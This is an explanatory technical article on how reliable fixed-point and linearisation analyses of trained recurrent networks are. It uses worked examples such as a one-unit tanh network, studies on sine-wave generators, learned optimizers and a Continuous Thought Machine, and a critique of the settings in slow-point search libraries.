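# How reliable is fixed-point and linearisation analysis of trained recurrent networks?

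## What a fixed-point analysis does and what it assumes

Fixed-point analysis is a method for working out how a trained recurrent neural network does its task. The analyst searches for states at which the network stops or almost stops changing, approximates the network's equations near each one with linear equations, and infers a mechanism from the result. David Sussillo and Omri Barak set out the method for trained networks in 2013, and researchers in neuroscience and machine learning have since applied it to networks that store memories, make decisions or classify text. The analysis produces a fixed-point portrait, which is the set of points found and a description of how the network's state changes near each one. The portrait relies on mathematics that holds only close to the points and on assumptions about the particular network that can be wrong.

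### Recurrent networks in two forms

A recurrent network has a state, which is a list of numbers, one for each of its units. It updates that state again and again as input arrives, so earlier inputs can affect later outputs. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of neural computation, set the two usual ways of writing this side by side. In discrete time, a function G takes the present state x and input u and returns the next state:

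x(t+1) = G(x(t), u(t))

In continuous time, a function F gives the rate at which the state is changing:

dx/dt = F(x, u)

Machine-learning work mostly uses the discrete form, and computational neuroscience mostly uses the continuous one. Simulations of continuous networks usually use the Euler method, which adds Δ·F to the state at each small time step of length Δ. *Analyzing rescaling, discretization, and linearization in RNNs for neural system modeling* (Caruso and Jarne, 2026) notes that the stepped version has the same fixed points as the original but a different condition for stability. In what follows, F means the change in state, so for a discrete network F(x, u) = G(x, u) − x.

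Training adjusts the connection weights until the outputs match the targets. It doesn't directly constrain how the network turns inputs into outputs, so finding that out takes a separate analysis. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) gives a simple example. A linear network receives a brief pulse of size z and must output z after a delay τ. With recurrent weights W, input weights b and output weights c, it succeeds exactly when cᵀe^((−I+W)τ)b = 1. A network can satisfy this equation with one pattern of activity that hardly decays during the delay, or with a long chain of patterns, each feeding the next, that amplifies the signal and brings it to the output at about the right time. Both kinds of network give the same output at time τ, so telling them apart requires examining their internal dynamics.

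### A network with one unit

The smallest useful example has a single unit, a feedback weight of 1.5 and no input:

dx/dt = −x + 1.5 tanh(x)

The term −x is a leak that pulls activity towards zero. The tanh function, which levels off at −1 and +1, limits the feedback. A fixed point is a state that the update leaves exactly unchanged while the input stays constant. Here the fixed points are the solutions of x = 1.5 tanh(x), which are 0 and about ±1.29.

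Behaviour near each fixed point depends on the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the update. Its entry in row i and column j gives the effect of a small nudge to unit j on the rate of change of unit i. With one unit, the matrix is a single number, the slope of F, which is −1 + 1.5(1 − tanh²x). If the slope at a fixed point is λ, a small displacement d from that point becomes d·e^(λt) after time t. The time constant 1/|λ| is the time the displacement takes to grow or shrink by a factor of e, about 2.7.

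| Fixed point | Slope λ | Small displacement | Time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | grows | 2.0 |
| +1.29 and −1.29 | −0.61 | shrinks | 1.65 |

The table describes all of the network's fixed points, which show how it stores one bit. Any positive starting state ends at +1.29 and any negative one at −1.29, with the unstable point at 0 as the boundary between them.

The linear formula agrees closely with the full equation at first, then overshoots it. Starting from 0.01, the formula, which uses the slope at 0, gives a state of 0.0739 at time 4, and the full equation gives 0.0737. By time 10, the formula gives 1.48 and the full equation gives 0.88. The formula's value keeps growing without limit, while the real state can never pass 1.29.

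Networks with hundreds of units rarely allow a solution by hand, so analysts search numerically for states where the speed function

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

is zero or very small. In the one-unit network q is zero at the three fixed points and peaks at about 0.022 between neighbouring ones, near x = ±0.66. A state with a small q is a slow point, and it need not have a fixed point nearby. Some slow points are ghosts, local minima of q at which the speed is not zero.

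With more than one unit, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian replace the slope. An eigenvector is a direction in which the matrix only scales a displacement, possibly flipping it, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and describe rotation. In continuous time, a displacement along an eigenvector decays if the real part of the eigenvalue is negative and grows if it is positive. A fixed point is stable if displacements decay in every direction, and a saddle if they decay in some directions and grow in others.

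Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, illustrate this with two equations, dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂. The system has stable points at (1, ½) and (−1, −½), and a saddle at the origin, where the eigenvalues are about 0.37 and −1.37. Saddles with only one growing direction interest analysts because states from a large region can converge towards them and then leave for one of two destinations. Running a network forward will find its stable points but not its saddles, which is a large part of the reason for minimising q instead.

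In discrete time, a direction decays if its eigenvalue of G's Jacobian has magnitude below 1 and grows if the magnitude is above 1. The time constant is |1/ln|λ|| steps, so an eigenvalue of 0.5 gives a memory of about 1.4 steps and one of 0.999 gives about 1,000. An Euler step of size Δ turns a continuous-time eigenvalue λ into 1 + Δλ. For the stable points above, a step of 0.1 gives 0.94, which is still stable, but a step longer than about 3.3 overshoots and makes the simulated point unstable. Caruso and Jarne state the general rule that stability in the stepped version implies stability in the continuous one, but not the reverse.

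To hold a continuous quantity rather than a single bit, a network needs something like a continuous attractor, which is an unbroken line, ring or surface of fixed points that attracts nearby states. In directions along the attractor, the eigenvalue is 0 in continuous time or 1 in discrete time, so a state pushed along it stays where the push left it. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) reports an approximate line attractor in a network trained to judge whether Yelp reviews were favourable. About 500 approximate fixed points lay along a curve, and favourable and unfavourable words pushed the state in opposite directions along it. The slowest direction had a time constant of roughly 1,000 words or word pieces, while the average review was about 175 words long.

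### Why eigenvalues are not the whole story

Eigenvalues describe what eventually happens to a displacement. They can be badly misleading about the next few steps. Take a discrete network whose Jacobian at a fixed point is

[[0.5, 5], [0, 0.5]]

The matrix with rows (0.5, 5) and (0, 0.5) can lengthen a displacement before shrinking it, even though both its eigenvalues are 0.5. It takes the displacement (0, 1) to (5, 0.5), which is about five times as long. The length is still about 5 after the second step and 3.75 after the third, and it first falls below its starting value at the sixth. The matrix with 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the same eigenvalues but halves every displacement at each step.

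The difference is non-normality. A matrix is normal if it has a full set of mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, and non-normal otherwise. The example is an extreme case with only one eigenvector direction. Changing its lower 0.5 to 0.4 gives it two, about one degree apart. *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)* (Kerg, Goyette and colleagues, 2019) explains that a normal and a non-normal matrix with the same eigenvalues carry an input forward in equivalent ways over the long run but can differ greatly over the short run. The example's large off-diagonal entry is a one-way connection through which activity in the second direction feeds the first.

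An analyst can detect this transient growth with little computation. In discrete time, the largest singular value of the Jacobian is the greatest factor by which one step can stretch any displacement, and it is 5.05 for the matrix above. For continuous-time linear networks, *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks* gives a test based on the symmetric part of the connectivity matrix, which is the average of the matrix and its transpose. If the leak term is −x and this average has an eigenvalue above 1, some displacement grows at first, even when every mode of the network decays.

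Trained networks do show the effect. Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, analysed a Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that classifies photographs over 50 internal steps. At its fixed points, the largest eigenvalue had a median size of 0.15. Judging by the eigenvalue alone, one would expect disturbances to vanish almost at once. But the largest singular value had a median of 3.2 and reached 74. Training raised the ratio of the largest singular value to the largest eigenvalue to about 23, from about 7 in a control whose recurrent part was still random. Hannagan leaves open what role, if any, the amplification plays in classification.

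### What the Hartman–Grobman theorem covers

The Hartman–Grobman theorem is the usual mathematical justification for linearising around a fixed point. It applies to hyperbolic fixed points, which in continuous time are those whose Jacobian has no eigenvalue with zero real part. In some neighbourhood of such a point, a continuous, invertible map takes the trajectories of the linear system to those of the full system and preserves their direction. In discrete time, the theorem requires that no eigenvalue has magnitude 1.

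The University of British Columbia notes *MATH 552 (2023W1) Lecture 8* (2023) state that, for continuous systems, equivalence in this sense depends only on how many directions decay and how many grow. A stable point with slope −0.61 is therefore equivalent to one with slope −60. The theorem can justify labelling a point "stable" or "saddle", but it does not justify an estimate of the time constant.

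The equivalence is also local. In the one-unit network, the linear system at 0 has no other fixed point, so the equivalence cannot extend as far as the network's fixed points at ±1.29. In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that no region in which a linearisation holds can contain several isolated fixed points, a cycle, or a transition between them. Analysts often want to explain transitions between resting states.

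The theorem also does not give the size of the neighbourhood. Lowering the feedback weight in the one-unit network from 1.5 to 1.01 leaves the origin hyperbolic, with a slope of 0.01, but moves the outer fixed points in to about ±0.17. The region that the linear system could describe shrinks with them, and the eigenvalue test does not detect this.

Excluding zero real parts matters most for memory, because holding a value requires a direction in which the state neither decays nor grows. When an eigenvalue is exactly zero, the nonlinear terms determine what happens. Venturi's *Stability analysis of equilibria in nonlinear systems* works through two systems whose Jacobians at the origin both have eigenvalues 0 and −1, yet the origin is stable in only one of them. The one-unit network has a zero eigenvalue at the origin when its feedback weight is exactly 1. The linear system there has no motion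 at all, but the network's actual state moves slowly back towards zero, taking about 450 time units to fall from 0.1 to 0.05.

Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, acknowledge the problem but report that it has not seemed to cause much trouble in practice. Computed eigenvalues in a trained network are seldom exactly zero, so the theorem usually applies formally. The practical difficulty remains, however, because the neighbourhood in which the theorem applies may be very small when an eigenvalue is very close to zero, as the weight of 1.01 shows.

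### The hypothesis and the claims inside it

Sussillo and Barak did not rest their case on the theorem. They proposed a hypothesis about trained networks: that linear systems around fixed and slow points, in the vicinity of the states the network usually passes through, can reveal how it computes. To include slow points they asked for a displacement δ at which the linear term of the expansion outweighs both the leftover speed and the quadratic term:

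|F′(x\*)δ| > |F(x\*)| and |F′(x\*)δ| > |½ δF″(x\*)δ|

At a true fixed point there is no drift, so the linear term normally dominates in some region around the point. At a slow point, the drift is larger than the linear term for very small displacements, and the curvature terms are larger for very large ones. The linear term therefore dominates at best in a ring-like region around the point.

Marraffa and colleagues reject the extension to slow points because, they argue, linear approximations hold around fixed points but not around slow ones. The two sides seem to mean different things by "hold". The theorem does require a fixed point, but Sussillo and Barak claim that the constant drift at a slow point is too small to matter while the task lasts, which an analyst can check numerically for a given network.

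Smith and colleagues say that the approach is not guaranteed to succeed. The hypothesis combines several claims, any of which can be false even if the others are true.

The analysis requires suitable points, which often exist only after the analyst has frozen something that changes during normal operation. Hannagan had to hold the network's running memory fixed at each step to obtain a fixed point, and that point moved when the memory changed. On average, the network's state was 41.4 units from the current fixed point and 5.9 units from the previous one.

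The analysis assumes that the search has found all the fixed points that matter. Minimising q from a given start leads to one nearby minimum, so analysts start from many states that the network visits, but this doesn't guarantee a complete list. In the one-unit network, searches that start from settled positive states all end at +1.29. An analyst with only those results would report a single resting state and miss the network's memory.

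The linear description also has to hold at the states the network actually passes through, and it can do so even far from the fixed points. Sussillo and Barak trained a network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies. Its activity circled far from the fixed points, but the linear term was still at least twice the quadratic one on all 51 trajectories, and the eigenvalues closely matched the target frequencies. Standard linearisation worked less well for Smith and colleagues on their own tasks. Errors built up so quickly over many steps that the team could compare it with the real network only one step ahead.

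Finally, the analysis assumes that the network uses the fixed points in its computation. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained 40 ordinary networks to keep a running total of whichever of two noisy inputs a cue selected. All 40 kept the total along lines of approximate fixed points. They then trained another network on the same task, with a penalty whenever a linear map could recover an ordinary network's activity from the new one's. This network solved the task with oscillating activity. It still had fixed points, each with its own eigenvalues and growing directions, but it did not store the total at them, at least not directly. Finding fixed points therefore does not show that the network uses them, which is why Sussillo and Barak, in their study of a three-bit memory network, also varied the input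 pulses and observed how close the state came to a saddle.

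## Choosing the input at which to look for fixed points

Before searching for fixed points, an analyst has to choose an input and hold it constant. The equation F(x, u) = 0 contains the input u as well as the state x, so the network's fixed points depend on the input chosen. A different input can move a fixed point, remove it or create new ones.

The one-unit network shows how. With an input added, its equation is

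dx/dt = −x + 1.5 tanh(x) + u

| Input u | Fixed points | Slopes at those points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.29, 0, +1.29 | −0.61, +0.50, −0.61 |
| 0.1 | −1.10, −0.21, +1.44 | −0.46, +0.44, −0.70 |
| 0.25 | +1.64 | −0.79 |

As the input rises, the lower stable point and the unstable point move towards each other. They meet near x = −0.66 when u reaches about 0.21, and neither exists above that value. Such a change in the number or stability of fixed points is called a bifurcation. An analyst who searched only at u = 0.25 would find one resting state and conclude that the network cannot store a bit. At that input, a ghost remains near x = −0.66, where q is about 0.0009.

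Whether an input flips a stored bit depends on how long the input lasts. If a network resting at +1.29 receives an input of −0.25, the only fixed point is now at −1.64, but the state slows as it passes a ghost near +0.66 and takes about 15 time units to reach 0. The state returns to +1.29 if the input stops before then and continues to −1.29 if it stops later. Predicting the outcome therefore requires two phase portraits, one with the input on and one with it off.

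### Four common choices

Zero input suits tasks in which brief pulses arrive with long gaps between them. Sussillo and Barak used it for their three-bit memory network and for a network that reports the average of the last two pulses. In the averaging task, each pulse lasts one second and the next comes 5 to 30 seconds later. Fixed and slow points at zero input can explain how the network holds two values during a gap, but not how a pulse changes them. When Sussillo and Barak replaced the averaging network with a series of linear systems, they still ran the full network through each pulse and used the linear systems only afterwards.

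Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2018), in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, made the same choice for the same reason in a two-bit memory network. They then reintroduced the pulses and checked whether one step of permitted input could move the network from each stable point to a state that would settle at a different one. The distance to the nearest state reachable in this way is a threshold for switching. It can be larger than the distance to the nearest state of any kind that would settle elsewhere, because the inputs push the network in only some directions.

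Searching at zero input usually means removing noise too. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) sets both to zero and starts its searches near the average activity of each of two rhythms. Removing the noise is reasonable if it only perturbs the state around a fixed point, but even small fluctuations can sometimes make two stored values indistinguishable.

Zero input is a poor choice if the network never receives it. Many tasks from neuroscience include a "fixation" signal that stays on while the network waits to respond. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) studies delay periods in such a task and keeps the fixation signal on while searching for fixed points, starting from 1,000 states from each of two memory periods. The input is constant during these delays, so the equation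 with a frozen input governs the network during them.

Using the average input is harder to justify. It works when the input varies quickly and only slightly around its mean, so that its effects largely cancel before the state moves far. Suppose the one-unit network receives an input that alternates between +0.25 and −0.25. The average is zero however long each value lasts, and at zero input the network has two stable points. If each value lasts one time unit, the state does stay near whichever point it started from, but if each lasts 50, the state travels back and forth between about +1.64 and −1.64 and stores nothing.

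If each condition of a task has its own constant input, the natural choice is to search for fixed points separately in each condition. If the network has a separate memory that changes as it runs, the analyst can freeze the input and the memory together at one moment. This gives a different fixed point for each moment, and the analyst must do further work to find out whether the network's state ever gets near them.

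### One fixed point for each sine wave

Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave generator needs its input throughout the task. The network has 200 units and a single input, whose constant level sets the output frequency. The 51 input levels are evenly spaced between roughly 0.25 and 1.25. The matching frequencies run from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per unit time, so a full cycle takes from about 63 time units at the lowest frequency to about 10 at the highest.

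They ran a separate search at each level, starting from states on the oscillation at that level. Every search found a fixed point in the middle of the loop that the state traces out. These points do not exist without the input.

At each central point, small displacements grow along two directions and decay along the other 198. The two growing directions have complex eigenvalues a ± iω, so a displacement in their plane rotates at ω radians per unit time as it grows. It would spiral outwards forever if the network were linear, but the nonlinearity confines it to a loop of limited size. Since ω closely matches the target frequency at all 51 levels, the input sets the frequency by changing which fixed point exists and how fast the state rotates around it.

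No single input would have revealed this. Zero lies outside the range of levels used in training, so a search at zero would have examined a condition that never arises in the task. A search at the average level, about 0.76, would have found one central point with a frequency of about 0.35, but it would not have shown that the input controls the frequency.

For the four slowest oscillations, the search found a second fixed point, outside the loop. Sussillo and Barak disregarded it because the central point worked in the same way as the central points at the other 47 input levels. That is a fair reason to leave it out of the mechanism they proposed, but the extra point is evidence that the phase portrait changes somewhere between the fourth and fifth slowest frequencies.

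Finding two fixed points also suggests that something is missing. Suppose each fixed point scores +1 if it has an even number of growing directions and −1 if it has an odd number. In a continuous-time network with a leak and bounded feedback, such as this one, the scores must add up to 1 at every input, as long as no fixed point's Jacobian has a zero eigenvalue. The one-unit network at zero input, for example, has scores of +1, −1 and +1. The central point of an oscillation scores +1, so a second point would make the total 2 or 0. Either the search missed at least a third point, or the second was a ghost or a point exactly at a bifurcation.

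### Starting at zero and then varying the input

In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) looked for fixed points at two different inputs in turn, and each revealed a different part of the mechanism. They trained recurrent networks to act as optimizers on four tasks. An optimizer adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error. The network's only input is the gradient, the slope of the error with respect to a parameter, and its output is the change to make to that parameter.

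They first searched with the gradient held at zero. This is a sensible place to start, because the gradient approaches zero as the parameters settle at a minimum. In a network that had learned to minimise the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a curved valley, the state always converged to the same fixed point. Near that point, the linear equations separate into directions that each follow

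v(k+1) = βv(k) + αg(k) + constant

where g(k) is the gradient at step k. Each direction keeps a decaying sum of past gradients, with β setting how quickly it decays. Optimizers designed by hand use the same technique, momentum, and one direction accounted for nearly all of it in this network.

In this formula, α is a constant, so doubling the gradient doubles its effect, and the formula cannot represent a network that takes proportionally smaller steps when gradients are large. To look for such behaviour, Maheswaranathan and colleagues repeated the search at gradient values across the range that occurs in the task. They found one attracting fixed point at each value, and these points formed an S-shaped curve. Towards either end of the curve, where gradients are large, a given change in gradient produced a smaller change in the parameter. The network had learned to lower its learning rate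 there. Searching only at zero gradient would not have revealed this.

The gradient changes at every step of a real run, so the state may not reach the fixed point for any particular gradient. The team says that several large gradients in a row pull the state towards one end of the curve. Whether they do depends on how quickly the state moves compared with how quickly the input changes.

### When the input changes faster than the state settles

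Fixed points at frozen inputs can give exactly the wrong answer if the input changes quickly. Take a two-unit network that multiplies its state by A under one input and by B under another:

A = [[0, 2], [0, 0]]  B = [[0, 0], [2, 0]]

Input A turns the state (x, y) into (2y, 0), and input B turns it into (0, 2x). If either input stays on, every state reaches zero within two steps. Both matrices have only zero eigenvalues, so an analyst looking at each input separately would report a single, very strongly attracting fixed point for each.

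If the inputs alternate at every step, A takes the state (0, 1) to (2, 0), and B takes (2, 0) to (0, 4). Each pair of steps multiplies this state by four, so after 20 steps it is about a million times its original length. If each input lasts two steps instead, the state is zero by the second step.

The largest singular value does show the possible growth here. It is 2 for both matrices, so each can double a displacement in one step. Now consider a convex region that the network never leaves. If the largest singular value stays below some fixed number less than 1 for every state in the region and every permitted input, then any two states in the region move closer at each step, whatever the order of the inputs.

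That condition comes from a theory of networks under changing input. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues, 2020) replaces the attracting fixed point with an attracting response. This is a trajectory that nearby states approach when given the same input sequence, and it may never stop moving. The number of such responses is the network's echo index for that sequence, so a network that can hold one bit throughout the sequence has an echo index of 2.

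Fixed points found at one constant input can be a good guide to the network's behaviour when the input varies slightly. Suppose that one step at the constant input multiplies the distance to a fixed point by less than M, where M is below 1, for all states close enough to the point. Ceni and colleagues prove that if the input varies by a small enough amount, however quickly, one attracting response stays within γ/(1 − M) of the fixed point, where γ is the most that the variation can shift the state in one step. With M = 0.9 and γ = 0.01, that distance is 0.1. The proof requires distances to shrink at the first step, so it does not cover a stable point whose Jacobian has a largest singular value above 1. The team expects a similar result to hold for stable hyperbolic points in general.

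The permitted variation can be tiny. One of their examples is a discrete network with a single unit,

x(t+1) = tanh(1.01x(t) + wu(t+1))

where u is random between −1 and 1 and w sets its strength. At zero input the network has stable points at about ±0.17. Two responses are certain to survive only if w is below about 0.0007. In a simulation with w = 0.01, all the starting states ended up on one trajectory, which switched back and forth between the neighbourhoods of the two former stable points. Random input about one-seventeenth the size of the stored value had erased the memory. A search with the input set to zero would still have reported a one-bit store.

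Very large inputs also leave only one response, because they push the units onto the flat parts of tanh, where the previous state has little effect on the next one.

The duration of an input matters as much as its size. Ashwin and Ceni (2023), in *Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions*, studied a two-unit network that switches between two inputs. The first input gives two stable points, and the second gives one stable point and a ghost where another pair of points has almost formed. In simulations, two responses could survive if the second input came only in short runs. With runs longer than about 30 steps, all starting states eventually merged into one response. The ghost delays the state as it does in the one-unit network, and a stored value survives if the input ends before the state passes the ghost.

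Ashwin and Ceni also prove, more generally, that if every input lasts long enough, the attractors at the frozen inputs set a minimum for the number of responses. There can be more responses than this minimum, because switching between inputs can create new attractors. To show this, they construct two one-dimensional maps, each with a single attracting fixed point, that have infinitely many attracting responses when they alternate at every step. Their simulations suggest that holding each input for at least two steps brings the number back to one.

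The same difficulty arises inside a network when some of its variables change more slowly than others. Wernecke, Sándor and Gros (2018), in *Attractor metadynamics in terms of target points in slow–fast systems*, test directly whether the state follows a series of target points. They find the target point for each moment of a run by freezing the slow variables and letting the fast ones settle, then measure its distance from the actual state. If the state follows the targets, the average distance should shrink when the slow variables are slowed further.

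They tested this on three neurons whose firing thresholds adapt slowly. When the thresholds changed at a rate of 0.00001 relative to the neurons' activity, the state followed its targets closely except when the targets jumped, and the average distance between state and target was 0.16. At a rate of 0.0008, the average distance was 0.89 and the state never came close to its targets. The targets jumped between four separate branches, while the activity passed smoothly around the three neurons as a wave. The thresholds were still more than 1,000 times slower than the activity, so a large difference in speed is not enough to justify freezing the slow part. This network was an unusually hard case because a symmetry in its connections stabilises the wave. With less symmetric connections, the targets still approximated the state well at faster rates.

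### A fixed point that moves at every step

Hannagan studies the Continuous Thought Machine, which receives a fixed image but has a memory that keeps changing. The model extracts features from the image once, then updates a state of 4,096 neurons over 50 steps, or ticks. As it runs, it keeps each neuron's recent history and a running average of the products of pairs of neurons' activities. It uses this average both to choose where in the image to attend and to classify the image.

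Hannagan froze the image features, the histories and the running average at a given tick, then repeatedly applied the update to the state. Across 256 images, the state settled in 3,055 of 3,072 cases. The other 17 cases, from ticks 4, 44 and 48, had not settled after 200 repetitions, and the four that Hannagan ran for longer had not settled after 2,000. In a separate check on 64 images, all 3,456 restarts from random states or from other images' states reached the fixed point already found.

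Every fixed point was stable. The largest eigenvalue, with its median size of 0.15, never exceeded 0.95, despite the brief amplification described earlier.

In normal operation, the fixed point moves at each tick, and the state is about seven times nearer to the previous tick's fixed point than to the current one. The small eigenvalues largely explain this lag. A single update typically removes about 89% of the state's distance to the fixed point, but the fixed point then moves by about 37 units.

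These frozen fixed points are useful because each approximates the next state, even though the state is never at the current fixed point. Hannagan checked this by using simple classifiers to identify which of 50 classes an image belonged to. The classifiers were right 82% of the time when given the fixed point at the first tick, and 81% when given the state one tick later.

The frozen analysis cannot explain why the fixed point moves, because it holds constant the memory that moves it. This movement matters for the task. When Hannagan stopped the state from changing after tick 4 but let the running average keep accumulating, final accuracy fell from 73% to 28%. The model depends on the variety of states it passes through, so reaching the right fixed point and staying there would not be enough.

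The Jacobians also suggested a feed-forward cascade, in which each pattern of activity drives the next, but this mechanism turned out to be wrong. The suggestion came from the Schur decomposition, a change of coordinates that makes any square matrix triangular. The eigenvalues then lie on the diagonal, and the entries above it are one-way connections between patterns of activity. In the trained model, the one-way part had 99% of the size of the whole matrix (measured as the square root of the sum of squared entries), compared with 71% for a random matrix.

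The model also produces travelling waves, in which different neurons peak at different ticks. If a cascade caused these waves, neurons further along it should peak later. Hannagan ordered the neurons by their average position in the cascade, using the Jacobian from the middle of each run, and found almost no correlation (−0.08) between position and time of peak activity.

Hannagan's explanation is that the Jacobian describes one frozen moment, while the wave lasts for the whole run. The memory changes at every tick and the cascade changes with it, so no single cascade can organise 50 ticks of activity. The state also stays close to the path of the moving fixed point, whose position accounts for most of each neuron's activity. The cascade affects only the small remaining gap. Ordering the neurons by the timing of the fixed point's movement did reproduce the wave, with a correlation of 0.82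 in peak times, although the one-tick lag makes good agreement almost inevitable.

The correlation of −0.08 is weaker evidence than it appears, because the eigenvalues can go in any order along the diagonal, and another order would give the neurons different positions in the cascade. But the argument about the changing Jacobian holds for any order.

### Following fixed points across a range of inputs

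An analyst can avoid relying on one arbitrary input by repeating the search over a range of them:

1. Record the inputs that the network receives during the task and how long each one lasts. Choose a range that covers them, and include zero only if the network spends time without input.

2. Run a fresh search at each of a series of values across the range. Following known points from one value to the next is not enough, because it misses any that appear along the way. In the one-unit network, an analyst who started at u = 0.25 and followed its only fixed point down to zero would never find the other two.

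3. Match the points at neighbouring inputs. For a small change in input, a fixed point x\* moves at the rate

   dx\*/du = −J⁻¹ ∂F/∂u

   where J is the Jacobian of F. In the one-unit network, the formula predicts that raising u from 0 to 0.1 moves the upper point from 1.29 to 1.45 and the unstable one from 0 to −0.20. The true values are 1.44 and −0.21. If an eigenvalue of J approaches zero, the predicted movement becomes very large, which is a sign that the point may be about to merge with another.

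4. Use smaller steps wherever the number of points changes. For a continuous-time network with a leak and bounded feedback, check that the scores of +1 and −1 still add up to 1. A different total usually means that the search has missed a point or accepted a ghost.

5. Compare the points with a normal run. Measure how far the state is from the fixed point for the current input and from those for the previous few. Then start the network from many states, give them all the same recorded input, and count how many separate trajectories remain. The runs must be long: in Ashwin and Ceni's simulations, 100 steps were too few for the starting states to merge.

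If a network has several inputs, the analyst should vary them separately. Marraffa and colleagues did this with a network that makes a choice based on one of two sensory inputs, selected by a context signal. Varying the input that the network should ignore made little difference to the phase portrait. When they varied the relevant input from −0.15 to 0.15, the two stable points that represent the choices stayed in place, but the number and positions of the other fixed points changed, so an analyst who tracked only the stable points would have missed the effect.

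The results should include the range of inputs over which each fixed point exists and what happens at the ends of that range. The one-unit network, for example, has three fixed points for inputs between about −0.21 and +0.21 and one outside that range. The lower stable point disappears at the positive limit and the upper one at the negative limit, in each case by merging with the unstable point.

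## Finding slow points by minimising speed

The analyst holds the input fixed and searches for states where the speed function q is zero or small, usually by starting from many states and moving each one downhill on q. The search settings affect how many points the analyst reports, and the search cannot show that the list is complete. Nearly every ghost it finds has a slow mode that may have nothing to do with memory.

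### The search step by step

The gradient of q is

∇q = JᵀF

where J is the Jacobian of F and Jᵀ is its transpose. For a discrete network, J is the Jacobian of G minus the identity matrix, so an eigenvalue of 0 in J corresponds to an eigenvalue of 1 in the Jacobian of G.

Sussillo and Barak worked out these derivatives by hand for their networks. Golub and Sussillo (2018), in *FixedPointFinder*, introduced a toolbox that computes them automatically, which makes the search practical for networks with complicated updates, such as the LSTM. Several other libraries now offer similar tools. A typical search goes as follows:

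1. Run the network on its task and sample starting states from the trajectories.
2. Reduce q from each starting state with an optimiser, keeping the weights and the input constant.
3. Stop when q falls below a tolerance, when it no longer improves, or after a maximum number of iterations.
4. Discard results that are still too fast.
5. Merge results that lie very close together, keeping the one with the lowest q.
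6. Drop outliers, which usually means results far from the starting states.
7. Compute the Jacobian at each remaining point, and its eigenvalues.

Sussillo and Barak used the Gauss–Newton method for the second step. The matrix of second derivatives of q is JᵀJ plus a term that multiplies F by the curvature of the update. Gauss–Newton drops that term, which vanishes at a fixed point. If J is invertible, a full step is −J⁻¹F, the same as in Newton's method for solving F = 0. In the one-unit network with no input, three such steps from x = 1 give 1.385, 1.292 and 1.288, and the last is correct to three decimal places.

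Gradient descent takes less computation per step but can converge very slowly. Near a fixed point, a step of size η multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηs² along a direction in which J has singular value s. With η = 1 and s = 0.01, 61% of the error remains after 5,000 steps. Plain gradient descent therefore makes the least progress along slow directions, which are often the ones the analyst wants to study. Optimisers that rescale their steps, such as Adam, can converge faster.

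### What the settings do

canns is a library with a version of this search for networks written in the modelling framework BrainPy. The table gives its defaults and the main ways in which each setting can change the number of points.

| Setting | Default | How it can add points | How it can remove points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting states | 1,024, with no added noise | More or noisier starts reach more minima | Starts from one part of the task miss minima elsewhere |
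| q tolerance for stopping | 10⁻¹² | A loose value leaves several unfinished results around one fixed point | A strict value lets such results converge and merge |
| Maximum iterations | 5,000 | A low limit also leaves unfinished results | A low limit leaves some results too fast to pass the final threshold |
| Final q threshold | 10⁻⁸ | A high value admits ghosts and unfinished results | A low value rejects useful slow points |
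| Uniqueness distance | 10⁻³ | A small value counts one point several times | A large value merges separate points |
| Outlier cut-off | 10, on a normalised scale | A high value keeps results far from the task | A low value deletes real points that the starts did not surround |
| Extra iterations for results with high q | Off | Switching it on can rescue a point from rejection | Switching it on can merge unfinished copies |
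| Number format | 32-bit | Very slow ghosts look like fixed points | Rounding can keep a real point above a strict threshold |

The speed threshold and the uniqueness distance also interact, so the program can count one fixed point as several. A result with speed function q has |F| = √(2q). If it lies near a fixed point, in a direction where J has singular value s, its distance from that point is about √(2q)/s. At the final threshold of 10⁻⁸, with s = 0.01, the distance is 0.014. Two results on opposite sides of the fixed point can then be 0.028 apart, which is 28 times the uniqueness distance, so the program counts them as two points. Many starts can produce a row of such results that looks like a line attractor.

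The uniqueness distance also becomes stricter as the network grows, because it is the Euclidean distance across all units. Two results that differ by 0.0001 in every unit are 0.001 apart in a network of 100 units and 0.0064 apart in one of 4,096.

The merging step is also flawed, because it can keep the same result twice. The canns code goes through the results in order and, for each one, keeps the slowest result within the uniqueness distance. Suppose results A, B and C lie in that order on a line, with neighbours 0.0008 apart, and B is the slowest. The code keeps B when it processes A and again when it processes C, so the final list contains B twice. Running the merge a second time removes the copy.

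Libraries differ in how they handle outliers. renn and BrainPy both have a function that deletes any point without a close neighbour. This can remove stray points around a line attractor, but it is unsuitable for a network that stores a few separate values, because after nearby points are merged each value is a single isolated point and the function could delete them all. In renn the default distance threshold is infinite, so the function deletes nothing unless the analyst changes it.

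rnntoolkit, a library for PyTorch networks, shows how default settings can stop a search too early. It uses Adam with an initial learning rate of 0.0001. Adam normally changes each coordinate by at most about the learning rate per step, so 5,000 steps can change a unit's activity by only about 0.5. A search that starts further away will run out of steps. The library has no final q threshold, so it returns these unfinished states along with the real fixed points. It does report a q for each result, but it calculates that value just before the last step and returns the state just after it. The analyst should therefore recompute q at the returned states and discard the fast ones.

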